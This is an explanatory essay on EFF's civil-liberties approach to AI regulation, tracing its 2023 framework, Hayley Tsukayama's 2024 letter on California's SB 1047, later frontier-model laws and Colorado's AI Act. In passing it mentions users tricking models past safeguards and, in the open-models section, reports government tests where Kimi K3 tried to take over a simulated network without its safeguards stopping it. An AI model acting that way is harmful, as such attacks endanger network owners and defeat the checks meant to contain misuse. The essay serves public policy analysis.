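# Hayley Tsukayama, the Electronic Frontier Foundation and the civil-liberties approach to AI regulation

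## EFF's 2023 framework: regulate uses, avoid licences, protect open models

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) is a San Francisco non-profit that has defended privacy, free expression and innovation in digital technology since 1990 through lawsuits, policy analysis, grassroots campaigns and its own software. Hayley Tsukayama, its Director of State Affairs, joined after nearly eight years as a consumer technology reporter at *The Washington Post*. According to her EFF staff page, she helps shape the group's positions on state bills and works with lawmakers and community groups on health privacy, surveillance and the right to repair. EFF listed her as a legislative activist in 2021 and still listed her as Associate Director of Legislative Activism in August 2025.

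EFF takes a civil-liberties approach, judging an AI law by its present effect on people's rights to privacy, equal treatment, due process and free speech. The typical concern is *automated decision-making*, the use of software to make or shape decisions about who gets a job, a home, a benefit or bail.

AI safety advocates want rules aimed chiefly at preventing catastrophic harm from the most capable AI systems. By catastrophe they mean mass death or very large damage, for example through AI-aided weapons, cyberattacks or loss of human control. They include academics, think-tank staff and many people at AI companies. Many people share both these concerns and those of civil-liberties groups. The two camps disagree about whether the law should step in before anything has gone wrong.

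*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, July 2023) gave the advocates' case for acting before harm occurs, rather than waiting for it and then punishing whoever caused it. Its 24 authors came from universities, think tanks and companies including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. The paper dealt with *frontier models*, the most capable general-purpose models of their time, and argued that nobody can list in advance what such a model will be able to do. Overall performance improves smoothly as developers add data and computing power, but particular skills can arrive suddenly, and users keep finding new ones after release. Safeguards are also imperfect, because people keep inventing ways to trick the model into giving forbidden answers.

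Models also spread. In February 2023 Meta offered the weights of its LLaMA model (the learned numbers that make it work) to researchers who applied, and within a week people had posted copies on several websites. So people may discover a dangerous ability only after criminals or hostile governments have a copy of the model, and fines and lawsuits do not reach them. Anderljung and colleagues did not think any 2023 model was that dangerous, but they wanted rules in place before one was.

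### The framework, claim by claim

EFF gave Congress very different advice in the same month. Its two-page *Framework for Legislating on Artificial Intelligence* lists Ernesto Falcon, then senior legislative counsel, as the contact. Tsukayama's name is not on it, and the positions are EFF's as an organization.

EFF starts by rejecting "the notion that AI regulation is needed to avoid catastrophe". This could mean that catastrophe is unlikely, or that it is possible but regulation is a poor way to prevent it, and those claims need different evidence. EFF doesn't estimate the risk or discuss any particular scenario. It argues that existing statutes already cover many of the harms that worry people, and that Congress can pass a targeted law where AI creates a new one.

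EFF's point about existing law seems right for ordinary wrongs, since fraud committed with a chatbot is still fraud. But laws against fraud or hacking mostly work by punishing people afterwards, so the point doesn't answer the argument of Anderljung and colleagues, who limit their proposal to harms so serious that remedies after the fact would not be enough.

The framework's next principle, which EFF has kept ever since, is to regulate uses of AI rather than the technology itself. (One sentence in the framework says the reverse because of a stray "not", but the heading above it makes the intended meaning clear.) EFF supports rules for automated decisions in employment, housing and criminal justice. It prefers a general privacy law for invasive uses of images and personal information, since that harm extends well beyond AI.

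The principle works best where the user is easy to find, such as a landlord or a police department. Anderljung and colleagues object that rules for a few identifiable users in sensitive sectors will miss the people most likely to do great damage. Howard (2023), in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment*, takes the principle further than EFF. He argues that a model is a mathematical function that turns numbers into other numbers, and that it does nothing until someone connects it to something. In his view, training one therefore cannot be a harmful act, and lawmakers should guard the places where harm would happen. He suggests securing the benchtop DNA printers that could produce a pathogen and requiring disclosure from anyone who connects AI to sensitive infrastructure.

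That list is sensible whether or not one supports licences. Its weakness is the sharp distinction between training and use. Developers run their models internally and give them to paid testers long before launch, and a thief could copy the weights before launch too.

EFF also warns Congress against "blanket limits on computing power", which it says would damage innovation and be "nearly impossible to effectively enforce". It doesn't explain why enforcement would be so hard, but Howard does. He says people can train a model together by joining ordinary computers over the internet, and the chips that train AI are the same ones that run video games, so enforcing a limit would mean policing personal computers.

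So far that hasn't happened. The best open model in Raschka's (2026) comparison, *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, came from Moonshot, a Beijing company, and the best American one came from Amazon. Enforcement across borders looks like the harder problem. Constantin (2026) reported in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that in July 2026 the White House accused Moonshot of using banned Nvidia chips. If the accusation is right, EFF's prediction about hardware limits holds up, though for a reason EFF never gave. Anderljung and colleagues accept a conditional version of Howard's point, that if millions of people could build frontier models, regulating their use might make more sense than regulating their development.

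### How a licence could entrench large firms

A *licensing regime* requires developers to get government permission before building or releasing a model. EFF wrote in the framework that if Congress gave an AI commission that power, "it would likely relegate the development of AI to Big Tech". EFF says small businesses and researchers would lose out but does not explain how.

A licence applicant has to pay for safety tests, outside auditors, secure storage and lawyers. Much of that cost is the same whatever the applicant's size, so it is a heavier burden on small developers. A hypothetical licence costing $5 million per model would add 25% to the costs of a developer that spends $20 million on its model, but only 0.5% to those of a developer that spends $1 billion.

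A new commission would need staff who understand frontier models well enough to write the tests, and many of the people who do work for the companies that build those models. Even in good faith, engineers from a large lab could describe careful development as whatever their lab already does. AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025), a commentary in favour of open models, objects that closed developers' practices already shape the emerging customs on risk, and that OpenAI and Anthropic have lobbied for developer licensing. Howard had noted in 2023 that many of the people behind *Frontier AI Regulation* had connections to OpenAI and Google. None of this refutes the case for licences, but it suggests that large developers would influence the tests.

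Even if the tests are cheap and fair, a licensing board can refuse an application, or delay it for a year while the incumbents keep selling. Howard thinks such a board would be "potentially the most powerful group in the world", since it would choose who gets to build the most powerful technology. He adds that licensed companies' advantage would compound, because their staff can use the full model to build the next one while everybody else gets a restricted service.

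In 2023 EFF led with market structure, though a civil-liberties group might be expected to start with the danger of officials choosing who may build AI. State power over a particular developer became a practical issue in 2026, with the export controls on Anthropic's models.

### What the advocates' licence would look like

Anderljung and colleagues anticipated most of these objections. They list centralised power, regulatory capture and government abuse among the risks of their own proposal. They also treat licensing as the most demanding option, after voluntary standards, reporting duties and a regulator that can issue fines. They write that licences would suit only the highest-risk activities and could be excessive for the models of 2023. They and EFF therefore largely agreed on whether to license those models.

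For the models they do fear, they cite drugs, aircraft and banking as examples of industries where a company must get permission before it sells or operates. They would consider licensing development as well as release, because someone could steal a model before it is released. To prevent regulatory capture, they suggest involving many interest groups in rule-making, using independent experts, and requiring officials to wait before joining the firms they regulated. It is unclear whether these measures would prevent capture by companies this rich.

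Their answer on fixed costs is more concrete. The law could exempt any model trained with fewer than 10²⁶ floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual arithmetic steps of training. In 2023 they put the computing cost of a run that size at close to $100 million or more. Under the hypothetical licence, the $20 million developer would then be exempt, as would most of the small businesses and researchers on whose behalf EFF objected. EFF's framework doesn't consider this option. The exemption would not help a company trying to join the leading developers. If it spends $100 million, the $5 million licence adds 5%, ten times the rate for the $1 billion incumbent.

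The exemption could also shrink. Developers get more capability from the same computing power every year, so a fixed threshold would exempt increasingly capable models. Anderljung and colleagues therefore suggest that the threshold could fall over time. They also worry that someone could take an open model from below the threshold and train it further until it passes the threshold. One possible fix they offer is to set minimal requirements for releasing the weights of models trained with a tenth or a hundredth of the threshold's computing power. At 2023 prices, those training runs would cost roughly $10 million and $1 million. A university lab that wanted to publish its weights could therefore have to deal with the regulator.

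The case for restricting open release is that it cannot be reversed, and no threshold changes that. A company that serves a model from its own computers can restrict it or switch it off as soon as it discovers a dangerous ability. It cannot do that with an *open model*, whose weights anyone can download, run and alter. Anderljung and colleagues think open-sourcing "can be an important public good", but they want developers to hold back frontier weights until release looks safe, much as security researchers keep a software flaw quiet until a patch exists. AI Frontiers, on the other side of the debate, concedes that open models may be impossible to withdraw if someone finds the danger only after release.

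### Open models, tested against 2025 and 2026

EFF took a much more relaxed view in 2023. It told Congress that "there is no inherent danger to open source AI" and that openness is just a choice businesses make. It argued that open tools build expertise outside the major corporations and give lawmakers more experts to consult, whereas closed systems are much harder to audit, even for government regulators.

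Developments since then support EFF's argument on competition. Raschka counts the days from when a publicly available closed model first reached a given score to when an open model with the same score had its weights released. DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind at its release, Moonshot's Kimi K3 was 95 and its successor Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64. By 3 December 2026, K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind and Amazon's Ergo was 177. Mozilla's *The state of open source AI* (2026) also counts eight open models among the ten with the most traffic in August on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many different models. Chinese developers built seven of the eight.

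These are large projects, though. K3.1 Pro has about 3 trillion parameters, and Amazon is a Big Tech company. In *Untangling AI Openness*, Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma argue that technology giants can use openness to entrench themselves, and that "open" is a poor yes-or-no label for a system with many parts, including data, source code and weights. Mozilla examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none came with the full account of training data required by the standard definition of open source AI, so outsiders can test these models but can't see what they were trained on.

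EFF's claim about auditing is also too broad. Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and America's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) test models for their governments. For their *Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), they ran closed American models with the safeguards switched off. Government testers can evidently get deep access to closed systems when the companies cooperate. Independent researchers usually can't, so open weights matter a great deal to them.

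The same assessment is the best evidence on danger. In July 2026 the two institutes set Kimi K3 to attack a simulated corporate network in 32 steps, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. K3 got to step 17 on average, against 28.5 for the best American models, and finished the whole attack in one attempt out of ten. On a separate test with 41 real software flaws, it never achieved the most serious kind of break-in, which the leading models managed on about 20. K3 was well behind, but it could sometimes take over a small, weakly defended network by itself, and its safeguards did not stop it from trying. These results make it harder to defend AI Frontiers' claim, made eleven months earlier, that even the best models gave bad actors "only negligible advantages".

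Moonshot itself acted as if openness changed the risk. Before it published the weights of K3.1 Pro in November 2026, it removed cyberattack material from the training text and from the practice environments in which the model learned by trial and error. The company said it did not want to release open weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", according to Baptista (2026), in *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow*. On Moonshot's in-house test of finding and exploiting software flaws, the released model scored 81.0%, while a similar version without the cuts scored 90.5%. Constantin reports that the older K3 had scored 33.3%, so the filtering removed about a sixth of what would have been a 57-point gain.

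EFF can point out that no licensing board ordered Moonshot's cuts and that the model kept its general coding skill. It can also cite Moonshot's argument that open models help defenders by letting more organisations check their own software, including old systems that nobody else looks at. An AI safety advocate can reply that the cuts were voluntary and modest. Moonshot reports that DeepSeek's open model V4.1-Flash scored 85.7% on the same test, higher than the filtered K3.1 Pro. Anyone with K3.1 Pro's weights can also train it on the material Moonshot left out, although the published scores don't show how much ability this would restore.

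"No inherent danger" is true in the narrow sense that publishing the weights of a harmless model harms nobody. But it has become hard to defend as a guide to policy, because once a model can do serious damage, open release leaves the developer unable to monitor, restrict or withdraw it.

A licence would not necessarily solve this problem. An American commission would have had no authority over Moonshot's decision. Anderljung and colleagues suggest that rules could instead govern which models people inside a country may use. For downloadable weights, that means policing downloads, which raises civil-liberties concerns again. AI Frontiers describes proposals in Congress that would have made downloading a crime. Mozilla reports that Washington debated a ban on open models in the summer of 2026 and decided against it.

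Under a milder proposal from AI Frontiers, frontier developers could, if necessary, get an outside evaluation before release, share the findings with bodies such as CAISI, and put their reasons for releasing in writing. They would not need permission to release a model. This is close to the lighter measures in *Frontier AI Regulation*, and to the kind of rules Tsukayama was addressing when she entered the debate with her 2024 letter on California's SB 1047.

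### What EFF has kept and what it has changed

In March 2025, Corynne McSherry submitted *Comments of the Electronic Frontier Foundation* (2025) to the National Science Foundation in response to the Trump administration's request for advice on an AI Action Plan. The comments keep the central principle of EFF's 2023 framework: "Regulators should focus on the use in question, not the tool itself." They also repeat the concern that small developers cannot afford the legal battles that large incumbents can.

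In 2023 EFF denied that regulation was needed to avert catastrophe, but in 2025 it objected instead that a focus on speculative, long-term disaster "pulls attention away from the AI-enabled harms that are directly before us". A person could accept that claim about priorities and still think the long-term risk is real. EFF also now asks of any proposed rule whether the harm is documented or speculative. That is a good question for most technology bills, but it reflects EFF's disagreement with AI safety advocates, who want to act on some harms before anyone can document them.

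EFF once described open source AI as free of inherent danger. It now writes of general-purpose tools that people may use for "both malicious and beneficial purposes", and it accepts legal constraints on those who misuse them. Its case for openness has moved towards government purchasing. It argues that agencies buying decision-making software should favour tools built on the transparency principles of open source, and should give public notice and take comments before adopting one. It had in mind recent press reports that the Department of Government Efficiency planned to use AI to help decide which federal workers kept their jobs.

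Under the heading "AI Licensing" in the comments, McSherry discusses copyright licences for training data, not government permits. Both kinds of licence have nearly the same economic effect, however. If developers must buy permission from rights holders before they train a model, companies that can pay, or that already own large stores of data, gain an advantage over newcomers. In its summary of the comments, EFF says such schemes would limit AI development "to the highest bidders". The permit commission and the computing limits of 2023 do not come up again, perhaps because an administration that wanted to reduce the burden on the industry was unlikely to propose either.

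In 2023 EFF argued that government should not ration computing power. On its current page about AI and competition, EFF treats the need for computing power as a cause of concentration in itself, even though no licensing commission exists. It warns that the scale of computing that many AI technologies require threatens to leave the field "in the hands of a few large corporations". It also lists barriers to interoperability and training-data licences as causes, and its remedies include antitrust enforcement and open source AI. A $5 million licence would add little to the costs of the hypothetical developer with the $1 billion budget, and a rival without a billion dollars could not build the same model whether or not a licence were required.

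## Tsukayama's 2024 letter on California's SB 1047, and the frontier-model laws that followed

In its 2023 framework, EFF gave Congress general advice. In early 2024 it had a specific bill to assess, when State Senator Scott Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat, introduced SB 1047 in California to place safety duties on the developers of the largest AI models. Tsukayama responded to the bill in a letter for EFF while it was before its first committees. Legislators later rewrote it heavily, so her criticisms apply to the March version.

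### What the bill required in March 2024

The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024) describes the 20 March version of the bill. That version covered any model trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, the threshold Anderljung and colleagues had suggested, and any model likely to perform about as well. Wiener estimated that the largest existing models had been trained with about 10²⁵ FLOP, a tenth of the threshold.

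Before training, a developer had to decide whether it could make a "positive safety determination". That meant reasonably excluding the possibility that the model had a hazardous capability, with a margin for safety and allowing for later modifications by other people. A capability was hazardous if it made certain harms significantly easier to cause:

- mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
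- cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that cost $500 million or more
- equally costly acts that a model carries out on its own and that would be crimes if a person committed them
- other threats of comparable severity

A developer that could make the determination certified it, under penalty of perjury, to a new state office, the Frontier Model Division. The committee expected that most developers couldn't make it before training. Those developers could still train the model, but they had to protect it against theft, be able to shut it down, follow a written safety protocol and test the finished model. They could then release it with safeguards, unless there was still an unreasonable risk that someone could use it to cause one of the listed harms. Developers didn't need the state's permission, so this wasn't the licensing regime EFF had warned about in 2023.

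The attorney general could seek fines of up to 10% of the model's development cost, excluding labour, and up to 30% for later violations. For a model that cost $100 million on that measure, the maximum fines would be $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

Three groups sponsored the bill. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund belongs to the movement concerned with catastrophic risk, and Encode Justice is a youth advocacy group. Economic Security California Action approached the bill as a matter of competition policy, and complained that Amazon, Google and Microsoft controlled both cloud computing and large models. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited AI researchers, endorsed the bill. A coalition led by the California Chamber of Commerce opposed it, as did Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group.

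### Support for one part of the bill

In a letter that Tsukayama signed on 26 March 2024, EFF took a "support if amended" position on SB 1047 (EFF, 2024). She asked Wiener to refocus the bill on CalCompute, a proposed public cloud computing cluster for researchers, start-ups and community groups. That amendment would have removed the bill's safety duties.

She wrote that assessing a system's risks "is good practice and should be standard" for developers, but did not propose a narrower legal duty to do it. Her case for CalCompute followed from EFF's worry about market power. She argued that a public cluster could compete with private ones if California funded it fully and kept it free of secretive agreements with its competitors. The Future of Life Institute, which supported the whole bill, had a similar concern, because the text let the state accept private donations for the cluster.

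CalCompute was easy to support, and the dispute over SB 1047 was about the rest of the bill. Chamber of Progress praised CalCompute while opposing everything else, and Mozilla (2024) applauded it in an August letter defending open models.

### Undefined terms and criminal penalties

The bill required developers to report safety incidents within 72 hours, including any in which a model autonomously engaged in a "sustained sequence of unsafe behavior". Tsukayama pointed out that the bill defined neither "sustained sequence" nor "unsafe behavior". She also asked who would decide which unlisted threats were of "comparable severity" to the listed ones, by what metric and with whose input.

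The bill's defenders largely conceded the drafting problem. Wiener said he had left some references to guidance and best practice open because the field had not settled its standards. The Senate committee called the language "arguably overly vague", and he promised to keep working on it. The phrase "comparable severity" is easier to defend, because mass casualties and $500 million of damage give a fairly clear idea of the scale. But that would help a judge after a disaster more than an engineer deciding beforehand what to test for.

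By 18 June the wording about unsafe behaviour was no longer in the bill. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024) shows that a reportable incident now had to be one that "demonstrably increases the risk of a critical harm". The "comparable severity" clause remained, including in the version that reached the governor after the August amendments.

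Tsukayama's objection to criminal penalties was weaker. She wrote that the bill would punish developers whose safety determinations turned out to be wrong. But to prove perjury in California, a prosecutor must show that someone willfully stated as true what they knew to be false, as Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024) explains. Wiener told other critics that "incorrect predictions about a model's performance are not perjury". Brookings acknowledges that some people feared an ambitious prosecutor might abuse the perjury clause.

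Her objection about honest mistakes was stronger. The bill protected a developer that reported a good-faith error within 30 days of finishing training and stopped operating the model. Tsukayama objected that problems "may not present themselves that quickly". Anderljung and colleagues had used the same fact to argue for early regulation. The March text reduced the problem slightly by treating a determination as unreasonable only if the developer had overlooked a foreseeable risk, one that a comparable developer or a recognised testing body had already identified.

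Legislators removed both provisions Tsukayama objected to. In June the Assembly committee eliminated the self-certified exemption that had replaced the positive safety determination, partly because it relied on developers judging a model that did not exist yet. In August legislators replaced the penalty of perjury with ordinary civil liability for lying in documents submitted to the government.

### The phishing email

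To show how hard it is to write a "safe" model, Tsukayama quoted the essay *AI safety is not a model property*, by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. They had found in small tests that language models can write persuasive phishing emails tailored to a particular person. Such an email might mention an urgent deadline and ask the recipient to click a link. The malicious part is the web page or attachment, which the model has no access to, and not the text of the email. To make a model refuse all phishing emails, a developer would have to make it refuse to write any emails, including ordinary marketing.

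The general argument is that a model's output can be harmless or harmful depending on facts outside the model. If so, a developer cannot certify that a model is safe by examining it alone, and defences such as spam filters and browser warnings belong where the harm happens. This is an engineering reason for EFF's principle of regulating uses.

The example works well for phishing, but SB 1047 covered only harms on the scale of mass casualties or $500 million in damage, and only where the model made them significantly easier. People wrote convincing phishing emails long before language models. Detailed help with making a pathogen is different because few innocent users need it and the danger is visible in the text, so a developer can refuse such requests without refusing to discuss biology.

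Hacking falls somewhere in between. A company checking its own software and a criminal checking someone else's may make the same request, so Narayanan and Kapoor's point applies. But developers can change how capable the model is, as Moonshot did when it filtered the training material for Kimi K3.1 Pro. Safety therefore depends heavily on context, but also on the model. The bill went beyond refusals, calling for testing, security against theft, and ways to trace harm to the responsible user, all of which are measures around the model.

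### Customer records and shutdowns

The bill would have required companies that rent out large computing clusters to check the identity and business purpose of any customer using enough computing power to train a covered model. The companies would also have had to collect payment details, including card numbers or cryptocurrency wallet addresses, and log the IP address and time of every access. They would have had to keep records of their compliance for seven years and give them to the Frontier Model Division or the attorney general on request. Tsukayama objected to the effect on privacy and to the unclear limits on official requests.

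Wiener answered that the checks would help keep malicious actors and geopolitical adversaries from misusing the technology. They would also have covered very few customers. A cluster that barely met the bill's definition could perform 10²⁰ operations per second at its theoretical maximum, so it would need more than eleven days at full speed to reach 10²⁶. Almost anyone who rents that much capacity is a company or a government. The threat to individual privacy is therefore small, though that doesn't justify letting officials get the records without going to a judge. The August amendments kept the seven-year rule but abolished the Frontier Model Division, leaving the attorney general as the official who could request the records.

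Cluster operators and many developers also had to be able to carry out a "full shutdown". Tsukayama worried about who could order one. She wrote that unclear powers could allow "troublesome government control" over models that people might be using for legal purposes.

The March text had more limits than her letter suggests. The attorney general would have to ask a court for a shutdown order, and the court could grant one only in response to harm or an imminent threat to public safety. But operators also had to be able to shut down promptly "in the event of an emergency", and it was unclear who would declare one.

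Most of the later argument concerned open models instead. Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford AI researcher, said the "kill switch" would destroy open-source AI, because a developer cannot switch off copies on other people's computers. Brookings considers the June wording ambiguous on this point. The final amendments resolved it by limiting the shutdown duty to models the developer controls. Because they kept the duty, they addressed Li's objection more fully than Tsukayama's. Tsukayama's question about who may order a shutdown, and on what grounds, became a current issue in 2026.

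### Who could afford to comply

Tsukayama predicted that confusing rules would leave "only those corporations with the most money" able to operate. Wiener replied that the bill's duties fell on a handful of developers whose models cost more than $100 million to train, and that most start-ups would have no new duties.

That was not quite guaranteed in March, when $100 million was an estimate of the cost of training a model at the threshold, not a condition in the bill. The clause about models with similar performance could also have covered a developer who had found a cheaper method. The Senate committee asked who would choose the benchmarks for comparing models.

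By June the bill no longer included the performance clause, and it covered a newly trained model only if the computing power used to train it cost more than $100 million. The final bill made a company that further trained someone else's covered model responsible for the result only if it spent more than $10 million on that training. These changes addressed most of the objection, but a well-funded newcomer trying to reach the frontier would still have had to pay for audits and a safety protocol, which would have been a greater burden for it than for Google.

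### Does catastrophe distract from present harms?

The letter's broadest criticism was that a focus on long-term catastrophe "pulls attention away from AI-enabled harms that are directly before us". EFF repeated the phrase almost word for word in its 2025 comments to the National Science Foundation. Tsukayama gave no evidence for this causal claim.

Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested a version of it in 2025 in three preregistered survey experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Participants read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its immediate social harms or emphasised its benefits, then rated how worried they were about various dangers. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the headlines about catastrophic risk increased concern about catastrophe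 without reducing concern about current harms. Participants were more worried about the immediate harms in any case.

This is good evidence against the idea that people have a fixed supply of worry, but we can infer little from it about a legislature, where a committee has only so many hearing days and a lawmaker can fight for only so many bills. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* lists agenda-setting, funding, expertise and regulatory attention among the questions the result leaves open. It also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential governance agendas can make documented harms less visible.

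In another version of the distraction argument, talk of existential risk attracts investment and hype by making AI sound powerful. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) offers the simpler explanation that ChatGPT caused the investment and the investment caused the worry. The paper does accept that technology executives could distract from present harms by resisting regulation while promoting self-regulation.

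California's record gives Tsukayama little support, since SB 1047 evidently did not stop lawmakers from working on other issues. Pluribus News reported that the legislature passed 20 of the 30 AI bills it considered that session. The Los Angeles Times' *AI safety bill passes California Legislature* (2024) counted roughly 50 bills, dealing with jobs and deepfakes as well as safety. One bill that EFF welcomed would have barred the state from buying AI services that failed to meet set standards.

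A bill against discrimination by automated systems is a better test, because it failed. KQED reported that Rebecca Bauer-Kahan withdrew it after the Senate Appropriations Committee narrowed it to employment. Technology companies had lobbied against it, as they had against SB 1047. A similar bill of hers had also stalled in an appropriations committee in 2023, before SB 1047 existed, so SB 1047 can't have caused that failure.

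Bauer-Kahan also chaired the Assembly committee that reworked SB 1047 in June 2024. If work on catastrophic risk was taking time from present harms, one would expect to see it in her office. She pursued both bills, and the recorded obstacles to her own were lobbying and another committee's amendments. That doesn't rule out some loss of time or political capital, but measuring it would require comparing hearing hours, staff work and negotiations across many bills.

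### The August amendments and the veto

The biggest change to the bill in August, which Tsukayama had not asked for, stopped the attorney general from suing over negligent safety practices before any harm was imminent. Anthropic, which develops frontier models, had persuaded legislators to make the change. THE Journal's *Anthropic Offers Cautious Support for New California AI Regulation Legislation* (2024) reports that the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, then told Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's "benefits likely outweigh its costs", though he was not certain. A commentary in Tech Policy Press compared the result to policing an offshore oil driller only after a spill. The complaint is serious because the bill's main purpose was to allow action before harm occurred.

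The amendments also scaled back CalCompute. The final text set up a consortium to plan the cluster but did not commit the state to building it. The R Street Institute's *Coalition Urges Governor Newsom To Consider Vetoing SB 1047* called CalCompute "a mere feasibility study". The amendments therefore met several of Tsukayama's objections but weakened the part of the bill she supported.

The Assembly committee's June analysis still listed EFF under "support if amended", alongside Oakland Privacy, a local civil-liberties group. That listing predates the August changes, so it does not show EFF's position on the final bill.

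Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. He wrote that the bill ignored whether a system was used in high-risk settings, for critical decisions or with sensitive data. That criticism is close to EFF's view that lawmakers should regulate uses of AI. But he also wrote that California "cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe" before acting, a reason for regulating that EFF had rejected in 2023. Newsom appointed a working group, with Li among its leaders, to recommend an approach better grounded in evidence.

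### SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act

Wiener returned in 2025 with SB 53, which relies on disclosure. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) describes the September version. Frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish and follow a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. They must also summarise their risk assessments when they release a model. Smaller frontier developers must publish only basic facts, such as a model's intended uses. All frontier developers must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. The law took effect on 1 January 2026, according to EPIC, a privacy group.

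| Tsukayama's objection, March 2024 | SB 1047 after the August 2024 amendments | SB 53 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| "Unsafe behavior" undefined | Gone since June | Most incident types require actual harm |
| "Comparable severity" undefined | Still there | Closed list of dangers |
| Criminal penalties for wrong predictions | Perjury clause gone | Civil fines up to $1 million |
| Customer records kept seven years | Still there | No such duty |
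| State power over shutdowns | Narrower; developers still need a shutdown ability | No shutdown duty |
| Costs only rich firms could bear | Applies above $100 million, or $10 million for further training | Main duties start at $500 million in revenue |
| Attention drawn from present harms | Still about catastrophe | Still about catastrophe |

SB 53 avoids most of the objections by requiring much less. In July 2025 the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection proposed that developers disclose whether they could shut a model down, but stressed that they would not need that ability. The September version dropped both the disclosure and a plan for independent audits. The law sets no standard for what a company's framework must achieve, so a company can comply by publishing a weak one and following it.

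The law kept CalCompute, again as a plan. If the legislature provides the money, a consortium must report by 1 January 2027 on how to create it. The University of California may accept private donations for the project. The law does not guarantee the full public funding or the independence from the companies that Tsukayama had asked for.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act similarly requires developers to publish safety frameworks and report incidents. It also avoids the disputes over customer records and mandatory shutdowns. Developers have 72 hours to report an incident, compared with California's usual 15 days. The version that passed both houses in 2025 allowed fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after negotiating changes that cut those limits to $1 million and $3 million.

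Oakland Privacy supported SB 53. EFF is not in the Assembly committee's September 2025 lists of supporters and opponents, but its absence does not show whether it approved, disapproved or was neutral. The lists cover only the California bill, so they do not show EFF's view of the RAISE Act either.

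## The rules EFF wants for automated decisions, and its defence of state AI laws

EFF wants more law on automated decision-making, whereas on frontier models it has mostly told lawmakers what to leave out. Landlords, employers, insurers, courts and police already use software to judge people, and EFF argues that these systems often contain bias. It asks for "meaningful transparency", due process for the people affected, and assessments of bias and other harms, and calls these only a beginning.

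Under the rules EFF wants, a tenant or job applicant would learn that software is involved, get reasons for a bad decision, and be able to correct wrong data and appeal to a human. An impact assessment would also require the company to look for discrimination before anyone complains. EFF likes impact assessments for that reason, though it resists the similar case that Anderljung and colleagues made for regulating frontier models early.

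### A higher bar for government

EFF says government systems must meet "a very high bar", meaning that any system that supports an important decision must be interpretable, explainable and auditable. It adds that many of the most popular AI architectures fall short. Taken literally, the standard would probably stop agencies from using large language models to decide who gets benefits or bail, since nobody can fully trace how such a model reaches an answer. That is a lot to ask, but a Medicare patient can't switch to an equivalent program the way a tenant can look for another landlord.

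EFF's main current example is Medicare, the federal health insurance programme mainly for older people. Medicare's new WISeR programme uses AI to evaluate requests for approval before certain treatments. EFF sued for information about WISeR and released about 1,000 pages of records, which it says show widespread delays and denials of care, and reports of patient harm. The records are better evidence about WISeR as a whole than about its AI, because a new approval step could delay care even if people handled every request.

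Tsukayama wants scrutiny to start when an agency buys software that makes decisions. In a July 2025 interview, *How US States Are Shaping AI Policy Amid Federal Debate* (Lima-Strong, 2025), she said that buying such a system is "not like buying a printer", and that procuring AI amounts to rulemaking. If a benefits agency wrote a regulation to investigate every claimant who had moved house twice in a year, it would normally have to publish a draft and take comments. If it instead bought a fraud detector that applied the same test, the only public document might be a contract. Her argument is strongest where staff follow the score, and weaker where they often override it, because the score is then closer to advice.

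Tsukayama wanted lawmakers to address private systems as well as government ones. In the same interview, she said she cared about both after Scott Babwah Brennen, who publishes annual reports on state technology policy, described a Texas bill that had been narrowed. The bill began as a rule against algorithmic discrimination in many industries, but its sponsor limited it to government use after objections, largely from his own party.

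### Colorado's AI Act and its replacement

Colorado enacted the first broad state law on these decisions in 2024. SB 24-205 covered AI systems that were a "substantial factor" in decisions about education, employment, loans, government services, healthcare, housing, insurance or legal services. EFF explains that a system was a substantial factor if it assisted in the decision and could alter the outcome. An employer could not avoid the law just by having a manager approve the software's choice.

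Developers had to tell the companies using their systems about foreseeable discriminatory harms. Those companies, which the law calls deployers, had to run a risk management programme and assess each high-risk system every year. They also had to notify the people affected, give reasons for an adverse decision and let them correct wrong data. According to a Future of Privacy Forum policy brief, people could also appeal for human review if feasible.

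EFF called the Act a solid foundation and asked for two main changes. One was to let people sue, because only the state attorney general could enforce it. Residents of Illinois and Texas have similar biometric privacy rights on paper, but EFF says people in Illinois get far more of that protection in practice because they can sue violators. The comparison is a good one, though private lawsuits can also punish small paperwork errors.

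EFF also objected to a "rebuttable presumption" in favour of companies. If a company followed the Act's procedures, the law would presume that it had taken reasonable care to prevent discrimination unless the evidence showed otherwise. EFF feared this would make it harder for a victim to prove a claim.

The Act never took effect. Legislators had delayed it to 30 June 2026 when Elon Musk's company xAI sued in April 2026 to block it. The Justice Department moved to join the case, arguing that Colorado violated the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection by making companies prevent unintentional differences in outcomes by race or sex while exempting some discrimination meant to advance diversity. On 27 April a magistrate judge suspended enforcement until the court ruled on xAI's request, as Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk’s xAI Seeks Injunction* (2026) reports.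 Colorado's attorney general had joined the motion that led to the order.

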